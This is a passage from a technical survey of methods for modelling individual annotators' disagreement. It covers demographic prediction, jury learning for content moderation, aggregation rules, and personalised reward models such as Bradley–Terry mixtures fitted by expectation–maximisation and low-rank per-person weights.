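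Neither kind of embedding helped with new annotators. When Deng and colleagues tested BERT-base on annotators absent from training, the annotator embedding lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 3.1 points compared with using the text alone. The embedding of label habits lowered it by 6.9 points on sentiment, the task where it had helped most.

### Do demographic traits predict individual judgments?

If traits such as age and gender predicted people's judgments well, a developer could model someone who had never labelled anything. But a difference between group averages doesn't mean that a trait predicts individual judgments well. Suppose 50% of women and 45% of men call a comment toxic, a gap similar to the one Ali and colleagues found between men's and women's ratings. If there are equal numbers of men and women, guessing "not toxic" for everyone is right 52.5% of the time. Knowing each person's gender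 doesn't improve accuracy, because "not toxic" is still the best guess for men and either guess is right half the time for women.

The ecological fallacy is the assumption that what is true of a group on average is true of its members. In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) tested whether information about group membership improves a multi-head model's predictions. They used 111,780 toxicity labels from 5,002 people and inserted a layer for each group, such as people aged 25 to 34, between the encoder and the heads. As a control, they assigned people to groups at random, which kept the extra layers but made the groups meaningless. For men, the average F1 was 68.0 without group layers, 67.7 with real groups and 67.6 with random ones. For women, the scores were 62.2, 62.3 and 62.4. They found no statistically significant differences for any group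 by gender, age, education or sexual orientation.

Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, used the same collection of toxicity labels and found clear gains. They put a description of the annotator's traits and survey answers before the comment, and their model predicted the annotator's rating from 0 to 4.

| Information besides the comment | Average error in points |
|---|---|
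| None | 0.88 |
| Identifier | 0.92 |
| Traits | 0.79 |
| Survey answers | 0.79 |
| Traits and survey answers | 0.69 |
| Traits, survey answers and identifier | 0.74 |

Several things could explain the different results, most importantly the baseline. In the ecological fallacy study, the baseline already had a head for each annotator, trained on about 17 of that person's labels. The baseline in the table had no information about the person. Traits can make up for some missing labels but add nothing once the labels are available. Fleisig and colleagues also kept the original rating scale, on which knowing that someone is strict reduces the error. The other team converted the ratings into two categories, which hides some of that benefit. Finally, Fleisig and colleagues had more relevant information about each person, including political views, the importance of religion, whether the person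 had been a target of toxic content, and whether they considered it a problem.

Detailed information about annotators can identify them. Fewer than 9% of the distinct sets of answers belonged to more than one annotator. If the same annotators appear in both training and test data, a model can memorise that the person with a certain profile is strict without learning how traits relate to opinions. An improvement of 0.19 points is so small that offsets alone could explain it. The poor results with identifiers don't rule this out, since an arbitrary code may be harder for the model to use than a description in words. Adding a code to the text also hurt the BERT models that Deng and colleagues tested.

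In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested the memorisation explanation directly. They fine-tuned the language model Llama 3 8B on five datasets with 2,614 annotators, giving it the text along with each annotator's traits (age, gender, race and education), an identifier for the annotator, both, or neither. When known annotators labelled new texts, traits improved predictions a little, identifiers improved them much more, and adding traits to identifiers made no substantial difference. For new annotators, none of this information improved predictions noticeably over using the text alone.

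They then compared known annotators who had a unique combination of traits with those who had a common one. Traits improved predictions mainly for the unique annotators, with no consistent gain for the others. This is strong evidence that the model was using traits to identify individuals, because a real link between traits and opinions should also have improved predictions for annotators with common combinations. The result covers four broad traits and annotators in the United States, so it leaves open whether survey answers like those Fleisig and colleagues used would help predict what new annotators will say.

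Xu and colleagues argue that traits need a model designed to use them. Their DEM-MoE is a mixture of experts, a set of small networks with a gate that decides which ones to use for each input. The gate receives a vector x that joins embeddings of the text, the annotator and the annotator's traits. It computes a weight for each expert,

p = softmax(Wx + c)

and then adds up the outputs of the two or three experts with the highest weights, each multiplied by its weight. There are as many experts as demographic groups, and training rewards them for differing from one another. Nothing assigns an expert to a group in advance, but Xu and colleagues found that the model used different experts for different groups, for example by race when predicting politeness ratings.

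DEM-MoE had the lowest average error on toxicity ratings for every demographic category. On offensiveness, it had the lowest error for every category except race, and on doctors' communication, for every category except gender, where it tied. It did worse than a fine-tuned Llama model on the safety ratings of DICES-350. Xu and colleagues point out that annotators' traits had little relation to the ratings in that dataset.

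These comparisons don't isolate the effect of traits. DEM-MoE also learned an embedding for each annotator, and in four of the five datasets, 85 to 92% of annotators appeared in both training and test data. The toxicity result is more informative because the overlap was only 40%, so the model often had to predict new annotators' ratings. But the reported errors combine new and known annotators, and the competing models differed from DEM-MoE in more than their use of traits. Training DEM-MoE with shuffled traits would show how much the traits contribute.

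A few labels from each annotator look more useful than their age, gender, race and education if a developer has to choose. It may also be worth asking annotators about their experience of the subject. In the study by Fleisig and colleagues, answers to such questions predicted ratings as well as demographic traits did, and the questions were less intrusive.

### Showing a language model someone's past labels

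A language model can also predict how a person would label a new item from that person's past labels, supplied in its prompt. Sorensen and Choi (2025), in *Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025*, used the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model. The prompt describes the task and any known traits of the person, then lists as many of their labels as fit, usually between 16 and 35. Sorensen and Choi trained the model first on more than 40 other datasets and then on the one they wanted to predict. In this second stage, every training prompt contained labels from only one person, which trained the model to infer a person's labelling habits from examples.

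Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, predicted an annotator's labels by giving existing models, including GPT-4o, ten of that annotator's other labels, with no further training. One version selected labels for texts similar to the new one, and another selected labels in roughly the proportions in which the annotator used them.

Both teams entered the competition that Leonardelli and colleagues describe. The table gives their errors in predicting individual labels. For irony and inference, the error is the share of labels predicted wrongly. For sarcasm and paraphrase, it is the average distance between the predicted rating and the annotator's rating, as a fraction of the scale.

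| Method | Irony | Sarcasm | Paraphrase | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the most frequent label | 0.316 | 0.239 | 0.362 | 0.345 |
| Opt-ICL, one past label | 0.305 | 0.185 | 0.216 | 0.321 |
| Opt-ICL, as many as fit | 0.289 | 0.156 | 0.119 | 0.270 |
| Opt-ICL, no training on the dataset | 0.316 | 0.191 | 0.123 | 0.257 |
| DeMeVa, GPT-4o, ten labels in proportion | 0.300 | 0.172 | 0.14 | 0.25 |

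Including an annotator's past labels in the prompt helped a lot on the rating scales. On paraphrases, going from one label to about 35 nearly halved the error, even though the prompt identified the annotator by a code and the model had trained on 400 labels from each of the four annotators. The model made far better use of labels in the prompt than of what it had learned about each person in training. Past labels helped much less on irony, a yes-or-no label. The full system made only 2.7 fewer errors per 100 irony predictions than a baseline that always gives the most frequent label, and without training on the dataset it did no better than the baseline.

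Traits again added little. Removing them from the Opt-ICL prompts raised the error on the irony task from 0.289 to 0.295 and made no significant difference on the other three tasks.

This approach should suit new people, since adding someone requires only a few of their labels. Sorensen and Choi list this as a potential advantage, but their results don't test it properly. The irony data, for instance, had 506 annotators in both the training and the test set. DeMeVa comes closer to a test because GPT-4o had no training on these annotators. With ten labels, it came close to the specially trained system on irony and sarcasm. But the DeMeVa results don't include a version without past labels, so they don't show how much the ten labels helped. The model also has to process the examples again for every prediction. Opt-ICL took 23.5 hours on one processor to predict about 18,700 irony labels, though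 Sorensen and Choi had not optimised it for speed.

Ignatev and colleagues found that one paraphrase annotator often gave a 0 to unrelated questions that the others rated below zero. The models copied this habit for that annotator and never predicted a 0 for two others who rarely used it. The models accurately imitated how these annotators used the scale, but much of the difference between these annotators might disappear if they had to say which of two pairs was the closer paraphrase.

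The models were worse at predicting disagreement about particular texts. In one irony item, a post recalled the days when people could live on small coins, and someone replied, "How old are you?" More than half the annotators considered the reply ironic. On straightforward-looking items like this, the models often predicted that everyone would agree. An annotator's ten labels on other texts may show that they often see irony, but not whether they would see it here. In that case, the models default to the reading they estimate to be most likely for annotators in general.

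## Jury learning, from predicted individuals to a verdict

A content filter has to keep or remove a comment, even when a per-annotator model predicts that 40% of people would object. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) proposed a way to turn many predictions into one decision. The developer chooses the makeup of a panel, a model predicts how each juror would rate the comment, and the system combines those ratings into a verdict.

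### The data and the model

The ratings come from *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (Kumar, Kelley and colleagues, 2021). For that study, 17,280 people in the United States rated comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan on a scale from 0 ("not at all toxic") to 4 ("extremely toxic"). Each of the 107,620 comments has five ratings, and each person rated at least 20 comments. If any rating of 1 or more counts as "toxic", two annotators disagree about a comment 35.9% of the time. People would probably disagree less about a random sample of comments, because the researchers deliberately included more of the kinds of comments that people had disagreed about in a pilot study.

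Each group of five people rated the same 20 comments. The item-by-annotator grid therefore contains small, completely filled blocks with little overlap between them, so a model can compare people from different blocks only through the wording of the comments they rated.

The model of Gordon and colleagues starts with three kinds of embedding. One represents the comment and comes from BERTweet, a language model trained on tweets, which the researchers fine-tuned. The second represents the annotator, and the third represents the groups the annotator belongs to, such as their gender and political affiliation. The model joins these into a single vector x₀ and passes it through a Deep and Cross Network, a design from systems that recommend films or products. In its standard form, each "cross" layer computes

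x_(l+1) = x₀ ⊙ (W_l x_l + b_l) + x_l

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. These products let the effect of a comment's wording depend on who is reading it, so the model can represent someone who minds insults but not swearing. Ordinary "deep" layers learn further patterns, and the output is a predicted rating.

### Drawing a jury

The user fills twelve seats, describing each one by traits such as "woman" or "Black liberal woman", or naming a particular annotator. The system then takes four steps:

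1. Draw an annotator at random for each seat from those who fit its description.
2. Predict each juror's rating of the comment.
3. Average the twelve ratings.
4. Repeat the draw many times (100 in the tests) and report the median of the averages.

In the tests, a median of 1 or more meant "toxic". If five draws gave averages of 0.8, 0.9, 1.1, 1.2 and 2.5, the median would be 1.1 and the mean 1.3. A few badly predicted jurors can distort some draws but hardly affect the median. But if the model misses the sarcasm in a comment, it may be wrong about almost every juror, and the median will be wrong too.

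The system also reports how often the draws reach each verdict. Suppose the eligible annotators' predicted ratings have a mean of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 1.2. The average ratings of twelve-person juries then have a standard deviation of about 0.35, and roughly 28% of juries would call the comment non-toxic. This percentage measures how much the verdict depends on which jurors the system draws, but doesn't account for the chance that the predictions are wrong.

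With many draws, the median is close to an average of the groups' predicted ratings, weighted by each group's number of seats, so the jury is mainly an intuitive way to set those weights. For example, a jury of six women and six men gives nearly the same verdict as averaging the mean prediction for all women with the mean for all men.

### How much of the accuracy comes from use of the scale

Gordon and colleagues tested the model on 24,545 ratings of 5,000 comments that were not in the training data. The table shows the mean absolute error in points on the 0-to-4 scale.

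| Information available to the model | Error per individual rating |
|---|---|
| Comment only (pooled model) | 0.90 |
| Comment and group traits | 0.81 |
| Comment, group traits and annotator identity | 0.61 |

The full model's error also varied less across groups. The pooled model's error was 1.12 for Black annotators and 0.83 for Asian annotators, while the full model's was 0.65 and 0.62.

To test whole juries, Gordon and colleagues used 550 comments that ten people had rated. They compared the average of the ten ratings with the average of the model's predictions for the same people. The error was 0.27, compared with 0.41 for the pooled model. They attribute this gain to knowing who the ten people were, because a small panel's average depends heavily on its members. If the errors for different jurors were independent, averaging ten would reduce a typical error of 0.61 to about 0.19. The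 actual error of 0.27 suggests that the model often misjudges several jurors in the same direction, although these 550 comments may differ from the rest of the test set.

Most of the improvement in predicting individuals came from the annotator's identity, and part of that could be a simple offset for how strictly each person rates. Gordon and colleagues did not test a model with only an offset, but they cite Kumar and colleagues as evidence that offsets help a great deal. Kumar and colleagues took toxicity scores from Perspective, a widely used classifier, and looked for the cut-off that best predicted whether a person would want to see a comment. A single cut-off for everyone was 37% accurate. Separate cut-offs for each age group, the most useful trait, raised accuracy to 44%, and personal cut-offs raised it to 68%.

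This comparison exaggerates the benefit of personal cut-offs. The shared cut-off did so badly that reversing every prediction would have been right 63% of the time. The researchers had chosen it to maximise the F1 score, which can be high when a cut-off catches most of the unwanted comments, even if it also raises many false alarms. They also appear to have scored each personal cut-off on the same ratings they used to choose it, often only 20 of them. People probably differ in strictness, but these figures don't show how much of the improvement from 0.81 to 0.61 an offset would explain.

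An annotator's strictness may deserve to count in a verdict on toxicity, because the jury has to decide whether a comment crosses a line and someone who rates everything high may really tolerate less. But a uniform offset in an annotator's ratings doesn't help predict their pairwise comparisons.

The model may also depend on having a juror's earlier ratings in its training data. Xu and colleagues rebuilt it with a different text encoder and found that it was often among the second-best models on their datasets but did much worse on the toxicity ratings. Far fewer annotators appeared in both the training and test data for toxicity than for the other datasets. This low overlap probably explains the worse result, though the toxicity data differed in other ways too.

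### The juries that moderators chose

Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities, most of them on Discord, to design a jury for an imaginary social media platform. Each moderator saw a sample of comments and filled twelve seats by gender, race and political affiliation. The researchers analysed 16 of the juries, because two moderators had used "other" to mean "anyone".

The moderators chose juries with 2.9 times the dataset's share of non-White annotators and 31.5 times its share of non-binary annotators. Thirteen moderators mentioned diversity, equal representation or fairness as a reason, and ten mentioned giving seats to groups that the sample comments targeted. Only about 1% of the people Kumar and colleagues surveyed were non-binary, so predictions for non-binary jurors rely on a small group of annotators.

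On average, the juries' verdicts differed from the pooled model's classifications for 13.6% of comments. Pairs of annotators disagreed about these comments 46.4% of the time, compared with 37.2% for the rest.

Gordon and colleagues attribute the changed classifications to the juries' greater diversity, but their comparison changes the model as well as the jurors. The jury model and the pooled model make different errors, so they would probably disagree about some borderline comments even if the jury matched the dataset's makeup. Running the jury model with the moderators' juries and again with juries that match the dataset would isolate the effect of the moderators' choices. The study also used an imaginary platform, so no real community could judge whether the new classifications were better.

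### Counterfactual juries

A counterfactual jury is the smallest change to the seats that would reverse a verdict. Let p_k be the number of seats held by group k and s_k its predicted rating. To turn a non-toxic verdict into a toxic one, the system looks for new seat numbers p*_k that minimise

Σ (p_k − p*_k)²

while keeping twelve seats in total and making the average rating, Σ p*_k s_k / 12, greater than 1.

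Suppose groups A, B and C have predicted ratings of 0.4, 1.0 and 1.8, and hold six, four and two seats. The average is 10.0 / 12, or 0.83, so the verdict is "not toxic". Moving one seat from A to C raises the average only to 0.95. Moving two raises it to 1.07, and the squared seat changes sum to 2² + 2² = 8. Moving one seat each from A and B to C raises the average to 1.02, and the squared changes sum to 1² + 1² + 2² = 6. This is the smallest change that reverses the verdict, so the counterfactual jury has five, three and four seats.

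Here, changing two of the twelve seats reverses the verdict, which shows a moderator that it depends heavily on the makeup of the jury. If all three groups had predicted ratings below 1, no allocation of seats could reverse it. The answer also depends on how finely the user divides people, because a search over individual annotators instead of whole groups can pick the few with the most extreme predicted ratings.

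### Rules for combining the jurors

The same jurors can reach different verdicts depending on how their ratings are combined. Suppose a comment counts as toxic at a rating of 1 or more, and seven jurors rate it 0 while five rate it 3. The mean is 1.25, so the comment is toxic. Under a majority vote it is non-toxic, because only five of the twelve jurors rated it 1 or more. Gordon and colleagues use the mean for ratings and a majority vote for categories, so the format of the labels can determine the verdict.

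Jurors can disagree in more ways when there are several options. Suppose a chatbot has four possible responses and a model predicts how twelve jurors would rate each one from 0 to 10. The jurors belong to three groups, and everyone in a group gives the same ratings.

| Response | 7 jurors | 3 jurors | 2 jurors | Mean | Majority contests won | Borda count | Lowest group rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
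| A | 6 | 1 | 0 | 3.75 | **3** | 58% | 0 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 1 | 4.33 | 2 | **61%** | 1 |
| C | 3 | 10 | 9 | **5.75** | 0 | 42% | 3 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4.17 | 1 | 39% | **4** |

Each rule picks a different response. A wins every head-to-head vote because the group of seven prefers it and forms a majority, but the other five jurors rate it 0 or 1. B has the highest Borda count, or average win rate against its rivals. C has the highest mean rating even though it loses every head-to-head vote. D wins under a rule that protects the worst-off group by choosing the response with the highest minimum group rating, but it is nobody's favourite. Some researchers also use this last rule to train chatbots.

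Every rule has a weakness in this example. The majority rule ignores how strongly the five jurors object to A. The Borda count depends on which options are listed. Removing D, which it ranks last, would make A the winner. The mean depends on how people use the scale. If the five jurors who love C had given it a 6, C would still be their favourite, but B would have the highest mean. The rule that protects the worst-off group is sensitive even to one group rating everything higher. If the seven jurors rated every option two points higher out of habit, C would replace D as this rule's winner, while the other three rules would keep theirs.

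The majority rule and the Borda count need only each juror's ranking. The other two rules need ratings that are comparable across jurors, and even a model that predicts every juror's ratings perfectly would not show whether they are.

### Who should choose the seats and the rule

More data can improve the predictions, but it can't determine who should be on the jury or whether a large benefit to a few people outweighs a small harm to many, because these are value judgments. Gordon and colleagues make the system's designer responsible for choosing the jurors.

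A pooled model already has an implied jury, which in the toxicity data is 74% White, mainly because of who signed up for the survey. A designer who fills twelve seats instead has to make a choice that others can see and dispute. The designer can also change the jury without collecting a new dataset, or use different juries for different subjects. In one example, six of the twelve seats go to women whenever a comment mentions #MeToo.

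One objection to jury learning is that the designer may have an interest in the outcome. Someone who wants a particular verdict could use the counterfactual search to find out which seats to change. Gordon and colleagues warn that a designer could exclude an affected group, by accident or on purpose, and that a platform could use its jury to avoid blame for its decisions. They also note that no single person selects the jury in an American court, where the two sides argue over who should sit.

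Their remedy is to publish each jury's makeup, let the public try out alternatives, and allow objections like the Batson challenge, in which a party to an American trial objects that the other side has removed jurors on forbidden grounds. This would make it harder to pack a jury unnoticed. But the published makeup doesn't show whether the designer chose the rule or the cut-off after seeing the results. Committing to the makeup, the rule and the cut-off in advance would be a stronger safeguard, and the people affected could help choose them.

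Even when a jury is fairly chosen, its ratings can measure something other than what a platform needs to decide. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) treats jury rules as ways of inferring toxicity, which nobody observes directly, from people's ratings, and lists selection bias and measurement error among the problems. In the survey by Kumar and colleagues, participants would personally have preferred to avoid only 37% of the comments rated at least "slightly toxic". They thought that 70% of the comments they did not want to see should be banned from the internet. A platform that removed every comment with an average rating of 1 or more would therefore be treating "slightly toxic" as a vote for removal.

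### What independent predictions leave out

The verdict in jury learning resembles a poll of twelve people, because the method leaves out the discussion that can change jurors' minds in court.

Burghardt, Rand and Girvan (2019), in *Inferring models of opinion dynamics from aggregated jury data*, looked for signs of this influence in court records. They had the final votes and deliberation times for 661 civil trials in Oregon and 2,117 in California, but no record of how votes changed during deliberation. So they simulated deliberation under different assumptions and checked which simulations best matched the records.

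In the main model, each juror starts with an opinion for or against the plaintiff. Every simulated minute, one randomly chosen juror may reconsider, adopting the majority's opinion with probability p and the minority's with probability 1 − p. Jurors become less likely to reconsider the longer they hold an opinion, although this stubbornness grows more slowly while the jury is deadlocked. The jury can stop at any time but is more likely to stop when it is close to agreement.

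Setting p to 0.5, which removes the pull of the majority, made the fit significantly worse, and so did removing the growing stubbornness. Models with independent jurors also fitted worse, except for one that fitted better on California's twelve-person juries in trials lasting 34 to 61 hours. The estimated pull of the majority was weaker in twelve-person juries than in six-person ones, which is consistent with earlier findings that larger juries more often fail to reach a verdict.

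Independent voting has trouble explaining the records. A twelve-person civil jury in these states needs nine votes for a verdict. If each juror independently favoured the plaintiff with probability 0.6, neither side would have nine votes about 76% of the time, yet deadlocked juries were rare in the data. Influence between jurors is a plausible explanation, but the study didn't measure it directly, and its preferred model still differed significantly from most of the data. Burghardt and colleagues also acknowledge that they can't rule out another explanation, that the evidence in many trials is clear enough for most jurors to reach the same opinion on their own.

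Adding this kind of influence to a predicted jury might not improve it. A designer might reserve four seats for people whom a comment targets so that their ratings affect the average. If the simulation then moved those jurors' ratings towards those of the other eight, it would undo much of that effect.

Discussion can also correct mistakes. *Voting, deliberation and truth* models a jury in which some jurors have forgotten or missed part of the evidence, and all of them learn over several rounds of voting how much weight to give one another. Similarly, an annotator who doesn't recognise a coded insult might change their rating if another juror explained it. Predictions based on ratings people made alone can't show which jurors would change their minds.

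### Using predictions to decide when to ask people

The same kind of model can identify cases that a panel of real people should review. *Venire* (Koshy, Choi and colleagues, 2024) describes a system designed for Reddit communities, where volunteers usually make moderation decisions alone. Earlier studies found that moderators of the same community disagreed on up to 23% of cases. Having several moderators review every case would make decisions more consistent but take too much time.

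Venire predicts how each moderator on the team would vote and recommends a panel when it expects disagreement. The moderator handling the case chooses whether to start one, and the panel's majority decides the case. Because people cast the votes, a bad prediction can waste moderators' time or leave a contested decision without panel review, but it doesn't directly determine the verdict.

Koshy and colleagues first tested the idea in a simulation, using the toxicity ratings that Kumar and colleagues had collected. They counted a rating of "moderately toxic" or higher as a vote for "toxic" and treated the majority vote of a comment's five annotators as the right answer. One of those annotators made the initial decision. If the comment went to a panel, a second annotator voted, and a third broke any tie.

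The best strategy for improving consistency was to send a comment to a panel when the initial decision went against the predicted majority. Sending just over 30% of comments to a panel this way made decisions nearly as consistent as sending every comment would have. Choosing the comments with the most predicted disagreement uncovered more disputes than choosing at random, but did not seem to improve consistency.

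The arithmetic of small panels helps to explain this. If five annotators split 3–2, one person drawn at random agrees with the majority 60% of the time, and a panel of three of them does so 70% of the time. If they split 4–1, one person agrees with the majority 80% of the time, but a panel of three always does, because the other two members outvote the lone dissenter. Review therefore adds more consistency when one person disagrees than when opinion is almost evenly divided. This consistency comes from overruling the dissenter, whereas the moderators in the jury-learning study used jury seats to give minorities more influence.

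In a second test, closer to real moderation, Koshy and colleagues recruited 34 people to apply a rule against rudeness from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit debating community. The training set had 3,280 comments with one label each, like most moderation records, and the test set had 200 comments with ten labels each. This time, a panel had to review about 60% of comments to come close to the consistency of reviewing all of them. The model predicted with 62% accuracy whether a comment would divide people, which was about as accurate as the participants' own guesses.

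Six moderators from other communities tried Venire on real comments from r/ChangeMyView while thinking aloud. Five said the predictions influenced whether they started a panel, most often because the predictions differed from their own judgment. Three said the predictions did not change their own view on whether to remove a comment, though people may not notice such an influence. One participant wanted a way to talk to the other moderators after being outvoted, since the panel counts votes but doesn't require discussion.

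## Reward models that differ from person to person

When a strict annotator compares two responses, their strictness lowers both scores equally and doesn't affect which one they prefer. A reward model that adapts to a person therefore has to learn what that person values in a response. One approach is to sort annotators into hidden groups and train a reward model for each group. Another is to learn features that everyone shares and fit a separate set of weights on them for each person. A third is to train a model that infers someone's preferences from a few of their past choices, with no further fitting.

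### Mixtures of Bradley–Terry models

A mixture assumes that each annotator belongs to one of K groups but that nobody knows which. Group k makes up a share π_k of the population and has its own scores, r_k. If annotator h belonged to group k, the probability of all their choices would be

L_hk = product over h's comparisons of σ(r_k(x, y⁺) − r_k(x, y⁻))

Since h's group is unknown, the probability of h's choices is the weighted average π₁L_h1 + … + π_K L_hK. Fitting the mixture means finding the shares and scores that maximise the sum of the logarithms of these averages over all annotators.

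That sum is awkward to maximise directly, because the best scores for one group depend on the scores of all the others. Expectation–maximisation, which the Dawid–Skene model also uses, works with a simpler lower bound. For any positive weights g_hk that add up to 1 for each annotator,

log(Σ_k π_k L_hk) ≥ Σ_k g_hk log(π_k L_hk / g_hk)

This holds because the logarithm is concave. The two sides are equal when

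g_hk = π_k L_hk / Σ_j π_j L_hj

which is Bayes' formula for the probability that h belongs to group k, given h's choices. The algorithm alternates between two steps:

1. Expectation: use the current shares and scores to calculate g_hk for every annotator and group.
2. Maximisation: hold these probabilities fixed and raise the right-hand side. The best π_k is the average of g_hk over all annotators. The best r_k comes from ordinary reward-model training in which each of h's comparisons has weight g_hk.

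The first step makes the two sides equal and the second raises the right-hand side, so the fit to the data never gets worse. With a large network, a few training steps can replace a full maximisation, provided they raise the right-hand side.

Suppose there are two equally common groups, and an annotator makes three choices that the first group would make with probabilities 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and the second with probabilities 0.4, 0.5 and 0.3. The products are 0.336 and 0.060, so the probability that the annotator belongs to the first group is 0.336 / (0.336 + 0.060), or about 0.85. The next maximisation step weights the annotator's comparisons by 0.85 when fitting the first group's scores and by 0.15 when fitting the second's.

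If the first group makes up only 20% of people, the probability falls to (0.2 × 0.336) / (0.2 × 0.336 + 0.8 × 0.060), or 0.58. The three choices are still 5.6 times as likely to come from a given member of the first group as from a given member of the second, but the second group is now four times as large. People in small groups therefore need to supply more labels before the model assigns a high probability to their group.

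To predict a new choice, the model averages the groups' predictions, weighted by the same probabilities. If the first group prefers response A with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.2, the person in the equal-groups example prefers A with probability 0.79. Before their three choices, the prediction would have been 0.55.

The result depends on the scores each group starts with. If all groups begin with identical scores, every annotator gets the same probabilities, every group trains on the same weighted data, and the groups never separate. Developers usually try several starting points and keep the best result. They also have to choose the number of groups, and a group may not reflect a shared taste. Annotators who click at random fit best in a group whose scores are all equal, so a mixture may put careless annotators in a group of their own.

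Developers can use the same steps without a separate reward model. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes extensions of Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) that infer hidden types of people and train a chatbot for each type.

### When the data can reveal hidden groups

Expectation–maximisation always returns some groups, even if the data cannot show whether those groups exist. In the worst case, each anonymous person provides only one comparison, so the data show only what share of people prefer each response in a pair.

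The table shows four populations comparing responses A, B and C. In every one, each pair splits people 50–50.

| Population | First choice among the three | Of those who prefer A to B, share who prefer B to C |
|---|---|---|
| Half rank A, B, C and half rank C, B, A | A 50%, C 50% | 100% |
| Half rank A, C, B and half rank B, C, A | A 50%, B 50% | 0% |
| All six rankings are equally common | A third each | 33% |
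| Everyone picks at random every time | A third each | 50% |

A pooled model gives the three responses equal scores in all four cases. But in the first population, B is a compromise that nobody ranks last, and in the second, C is the compromise.

Asking each person for a first choice among all three responses distinguishes the first two populations from each other and from the rest. It cannot separate the last two, but a second comparison from the same person can. A full ranking also works, because it links several pairwise answers from one person even if the developer doesn't know who that person is. According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, Chidambaram and colleagues argued in 2024 that binary labels mix different groups' signals in a way that no method can undo without additional structure, and they recommended ternary or otherwise richer feedback.

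The number of linked comparisons needed depends on what else the developer assumes. With two groups, three pairs of responses and no other assumptions, the developer has seven unknowns to estimate: one group's share and each group's probability of preferring the first response in each pair. One label per person gives three observed frequencies, one for each pair. If every person labels two of the three pairs, the developer also learns how often a person's answers to any two pairs match, which brings the total to six. If every person labels all three, the total is seven. As long as the groups differ on every pair, enough data then determine all seven unknowns, although the order of the groups is arbitrary.

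Stronger assumptions can sometimes replace missing labels. In a single Bradley–Terry model, log-odds add, so if A beats B and B beats C with log-odds of 1 each, A must beat C with log-odds of 2. A mixture of such models usually breaks this rule, so even anonymous single comparisons can show that one set of scores doesn't fit. But a population of identical people who don't follow the Bradley–Terry model would break it too.

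A "three-way" label can also mean a choice between A, B and a tie, which helps distinguish indifference from groups with opposing preferences. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) treats this distinction as a more basic problem than finding the groups, and examines whether disagreement comes from lasting differences, from answers that a forced choice hides, or from both. Offering a tie addresses the second possibility, but it doesn't show whether the people who chose A on one pair also chose A on another.

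Anonymous comparisons also don't determine how strong people's preferences are on average, as the Pell Grant example showed for pooled reward models. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) extends this result to DPO, which also fits averaged choice probabilities, so it isn't guaranteed to produce the chatbot that maximises people's average reward. Linking each person's comparisons would let a developer estimate that person's score gaps before averaging across people, but the developer would still have to assume that one unit means the same to everybody.

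### Shared features with personal weights

A mixture puts each person in one group. A more flexible model learns d features of a response, φ₁ to φ_d, and gives every person their own weights:

r_h(x, y) = w_h1 φ₁(x, y) + … + w_hd φ_d(x, y)

The Bradley–Terry formula then turns differences in r_h into probabilities. Suppose the two features are brevity and warmth, with values of 2 and 0 for response A and 0 and 1 for response B. Someone with weights of 1 and 0.5 gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 0.5, and prefers A with probability 0.82. Someone with weights of 0.2 and 1.5 gives them scores of 0.4 and 1.5, and prefers A with probability 0.25. In practice the model learns the features from the comparisons, so they need not have simple names.

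If each feature is one group's reward model and each person puts all their weight on a single feature, the model becomes a mixture of known reward models. Intermediate weights let it represent people who share some tastes with several groups.

The developer first fits the features and the training annotators' weights together. For a new person, the developer keeps the features fixed and fits only that person's weights. This second step is ordinary logistic regression with few weights to fit, and it has no misleading local optima. If a language model represents each response as 4,096 numbers and each feature is a weighted sum of them, ten features need 40,960 shared weights, plus ten for each person. Separate linear models for 643 people would need about 2.6 million weights.

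Three teams proposed this architecture at about the same time. Barreto and colleagues call theirs a reward-feature model. They train the whole language model along with the features and let a person's weights be positive or negative. They warn against learning too many features, because the model can then treat each annotator separately instead of finding what annotators have in common. Their experiments used simulated annotators and reward models in place of people.

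*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) requires each person's weights to be non-negative and add up to 1, so everyone's score is a weighted average of the same few reward functions. For any two responses, the gap between a person's scores must lie between the smallest and largest gaps that those functions give. If every function favours the longer of two responses, the model cannot represent someone who prefers the shorter one. In the experiments, the shared part was a linear layer on top of an existing reward model that training left unchanged. The loss averages over each annotator's labels before summing across annotators, so people who label a lot don't dominate the features.

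*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) presents a version called PReF and focuses on making training stable. Learning features and weights together is harder than fitting either one alone, because each depends on the other and poor starting values can lead to poor solutions. PReF finds starting values by arranging the labels in a grid of annotators and pairs and applying singular value decomposition, a standard way to approximate a large table with a few patterns. It then improves these values by fitting the Bradley–Terry probabilities, with a penalty on large weights.

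The penalty addresses an ambiguity that all these models share. Doubling a feature and halving everyone's weight on it leaves every score unchanged. So does replacing brevity and warmth with their sum and difference and changing each person's weights from a and b to (a + b)/2 and (a − b)/2. The comparisons can identify a person's scores without identifying the features, so a developer should be wary of treating a person's weight on "feature 3" as a fact about that person.

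PReF also chooses which pair of responses to ask a new person about next, picking the pair whose predicted score gap is most uncertain given the answers so far. If the first ten questions contrasted short responses with long ones, the next might contrast formal and informal responses of the same length. The calculation gives less weight to earlier questions whose answers the model could already predict with confidence, because those answers added little information.

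PAL, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2024, assumes that each person has an ideal point and prefers responses closer to it. In one version, the ideal point is a weighted average of a few shared prototypes. Someone whose ideal answer has 200 words would prefer one with 250 words to one with 100 or 600. A score that simply multiplies length by a weight could not produce this order, since it always ranks either the longest or the shortest answer first.

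The difference is smaller than it looks. If f(y) is the position of response y and z_h is the person's ideal point, the squared distances give a score gap of

|f(y′)|² − |f(y)|² + 2 z_h · (f(y) − f(y′))

The first two terms are the same for everybody, and the last is a weighted sum of features, with the coordinates of the ideal point as weights. A linear model could therefore represent the same preferences if it included the squared length of f(y) as an extra feature. Bose and colleagues also show that a second version of PAL, in which the ideal point depends on the prompt, is exactly a weighted sum.

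| Model | How it represents a person | How it differs from the others |
|---|---|---|
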